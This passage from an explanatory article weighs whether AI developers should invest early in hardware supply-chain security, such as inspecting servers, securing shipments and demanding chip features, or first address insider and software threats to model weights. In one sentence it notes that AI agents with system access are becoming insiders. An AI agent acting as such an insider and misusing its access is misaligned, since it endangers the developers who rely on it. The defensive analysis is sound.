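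A false address is also less useful for an AI cluster than for a single router, because few buyers order thousands of accelerator servers at once and the equipment must eventually reach a large building with an unusual supply of electricity. Routing the shipment through an extra warehouse to hide its destination gives more people access to it. A buyer might do better to send its own staff with the most sensitive equipment, such as the servers that hold decryption keys, and rely on random assignment for the rest.

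Buyers have limited power to demand more from the makers because, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, only a few companies make the most important AI hardware. A developer that asks for audited firmware or an unusual delivery arrangement may have no other supplier if the maker refuses. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using several suppliers where possible and other protections where it isn't. Large buyers could also agree on a common list of demands, since a maker is more likely to change a chip for several customers than for one.

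Public information about what AI developers check on delivery is harder to find. In 2024, RAND observed that some developers' published safety policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. It accepted that companies have good reasons to keep parts of their security plans private. An attacker who knew which servers a company X-rayed could alter the others. The Soviet engineers who bugged the typewriters designed their implant to defeat an American detector.

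If a developer keeps its inspection programme secret, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has one. The developer could publish the share of its servers that it inspects, and have an outside reviewer confirm the figure, without revealing its methods or which servers it chooses.

The SL5 draft offers some indirect evidence that developers take the problem seriously. Its acknowledgements include the heads of security at OpenAI and, formerly, Google DeepMind, and the deputy head of security at Anthropic. But the draft states that being listed does not imply endorsement, and the acknowledgements don't show that these companies carry out the tests.

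### Should hardware come first?

RAND generally advises doing the lower levels properly before spending on the higher ones, because the cost rises steeply. Most hardware checks would then come late, after strong passwords, prompt software updates and protection against dishonest employees.

#### The case for insiders and software first

An attacker will usually choose the easiest route that works. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a major risk and that countering them deserves a lot of effort. A foreign agency can approach an employee without revealing who it is, by posing as a campaigner for openness or as a company that pays people to try a new product. In one of RAND's simpler hypothetical examples, an agency persuades a local criminal to offer someone $1,000. Intercepting a shipment, by contrast, requires a workshop, a team and knowledge of the shipping route.

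Software also gives attackers many ways in. RAND counted almost 30,000 critical vulnerabilities publicly reported over a decade, and even people with very little expertise can use ready-made tools to search a network for known ones. RAND also knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had permanently leaked. Neither of the leaks it cites, from Meta and Mistral, is known to have involved altered hardware.

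A company therefore spends its money badly if it X-rays its servers while hundreds of employees can copy the model weights. Guo and Tomlinson add that AI agents with access to a company's systems are also becoming insiders, so the insider risk is growing.

#### The case for starting on hardware now

Thiergart and colleagues base their argument on how long hardware changes take, not on a claim that hardware attacks are more common. A company can change its password rules in a week and reduce the number of people with access to the weights in a few months, but it can't add memory isolation or tamper protection to a chip after the factory has made it. If a new accelerator takes three years from the first design decisions to delivery, a buyer who asks for a feature in January 2027 would get it in 2030, too late for the task force's goal of making SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

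One of the main cases the task force considers is a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose models a state would have strong reasons to steal. It cites forecasts from OpenAI and from Anthropic's chief executive that this stage could come by about 2028. If those forecasts are wrong, an early start is less urgent. The task force exists to promote SL5, which gives it a reason to stress the deadline, but its motives don't affect how long a chip takes to design.

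The cost of some hardware attacks has also fallen. The USB plugs with hidden radios in the NSA's catalogue cost more than $20,000 each. By 2024, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device cost $180, according to RAND. Such a cable is much simpler than an implant on an accelerator board, so these prices are little help in estimating the cost of stealing weights with an implant. But they suggest that a company should not leave all defenses against malicious hardware to the later stages of its plan.

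#### Where the two sides disagree

Separating what a company has to order early from what it has to operate every day resolves much of the dispute. RAND makes the same exception to its own advice, saying that a company that needs to climb several levels within a few years should identify the slowest measures and start on them while still working on the lower levels.

Some hardware features also protect against insiders and hackers. If an accelerator blocks the server from reading its memory, neither a dishonest administrator nor someone who has broken into the operating system can read the weights there. This may be why RAND's experts, who disagreed about much else, overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as a next step.

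The main conflict is over measures that protect against little except tampering, such as X-raying every board, keeping reference samples from each production batch, and destroying failed parts instead of sending them for repair. These measures take money and staff from other security work, and they can delay a cluster that earns nothing until it is running. Their value also depends on the attacker's other options. A state that can bribe an employee has little need for an implant, but it may turn to one once the company has closed the easier routes.

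Inspecting every server is probably premature for a company that does not yet control access to its model weights. Adding a right to test the hardware and a list of required security features to the next purchase contract is much cheaper, and a company that waits until it has secured its weights could buy a whole generation of chips without those terms.
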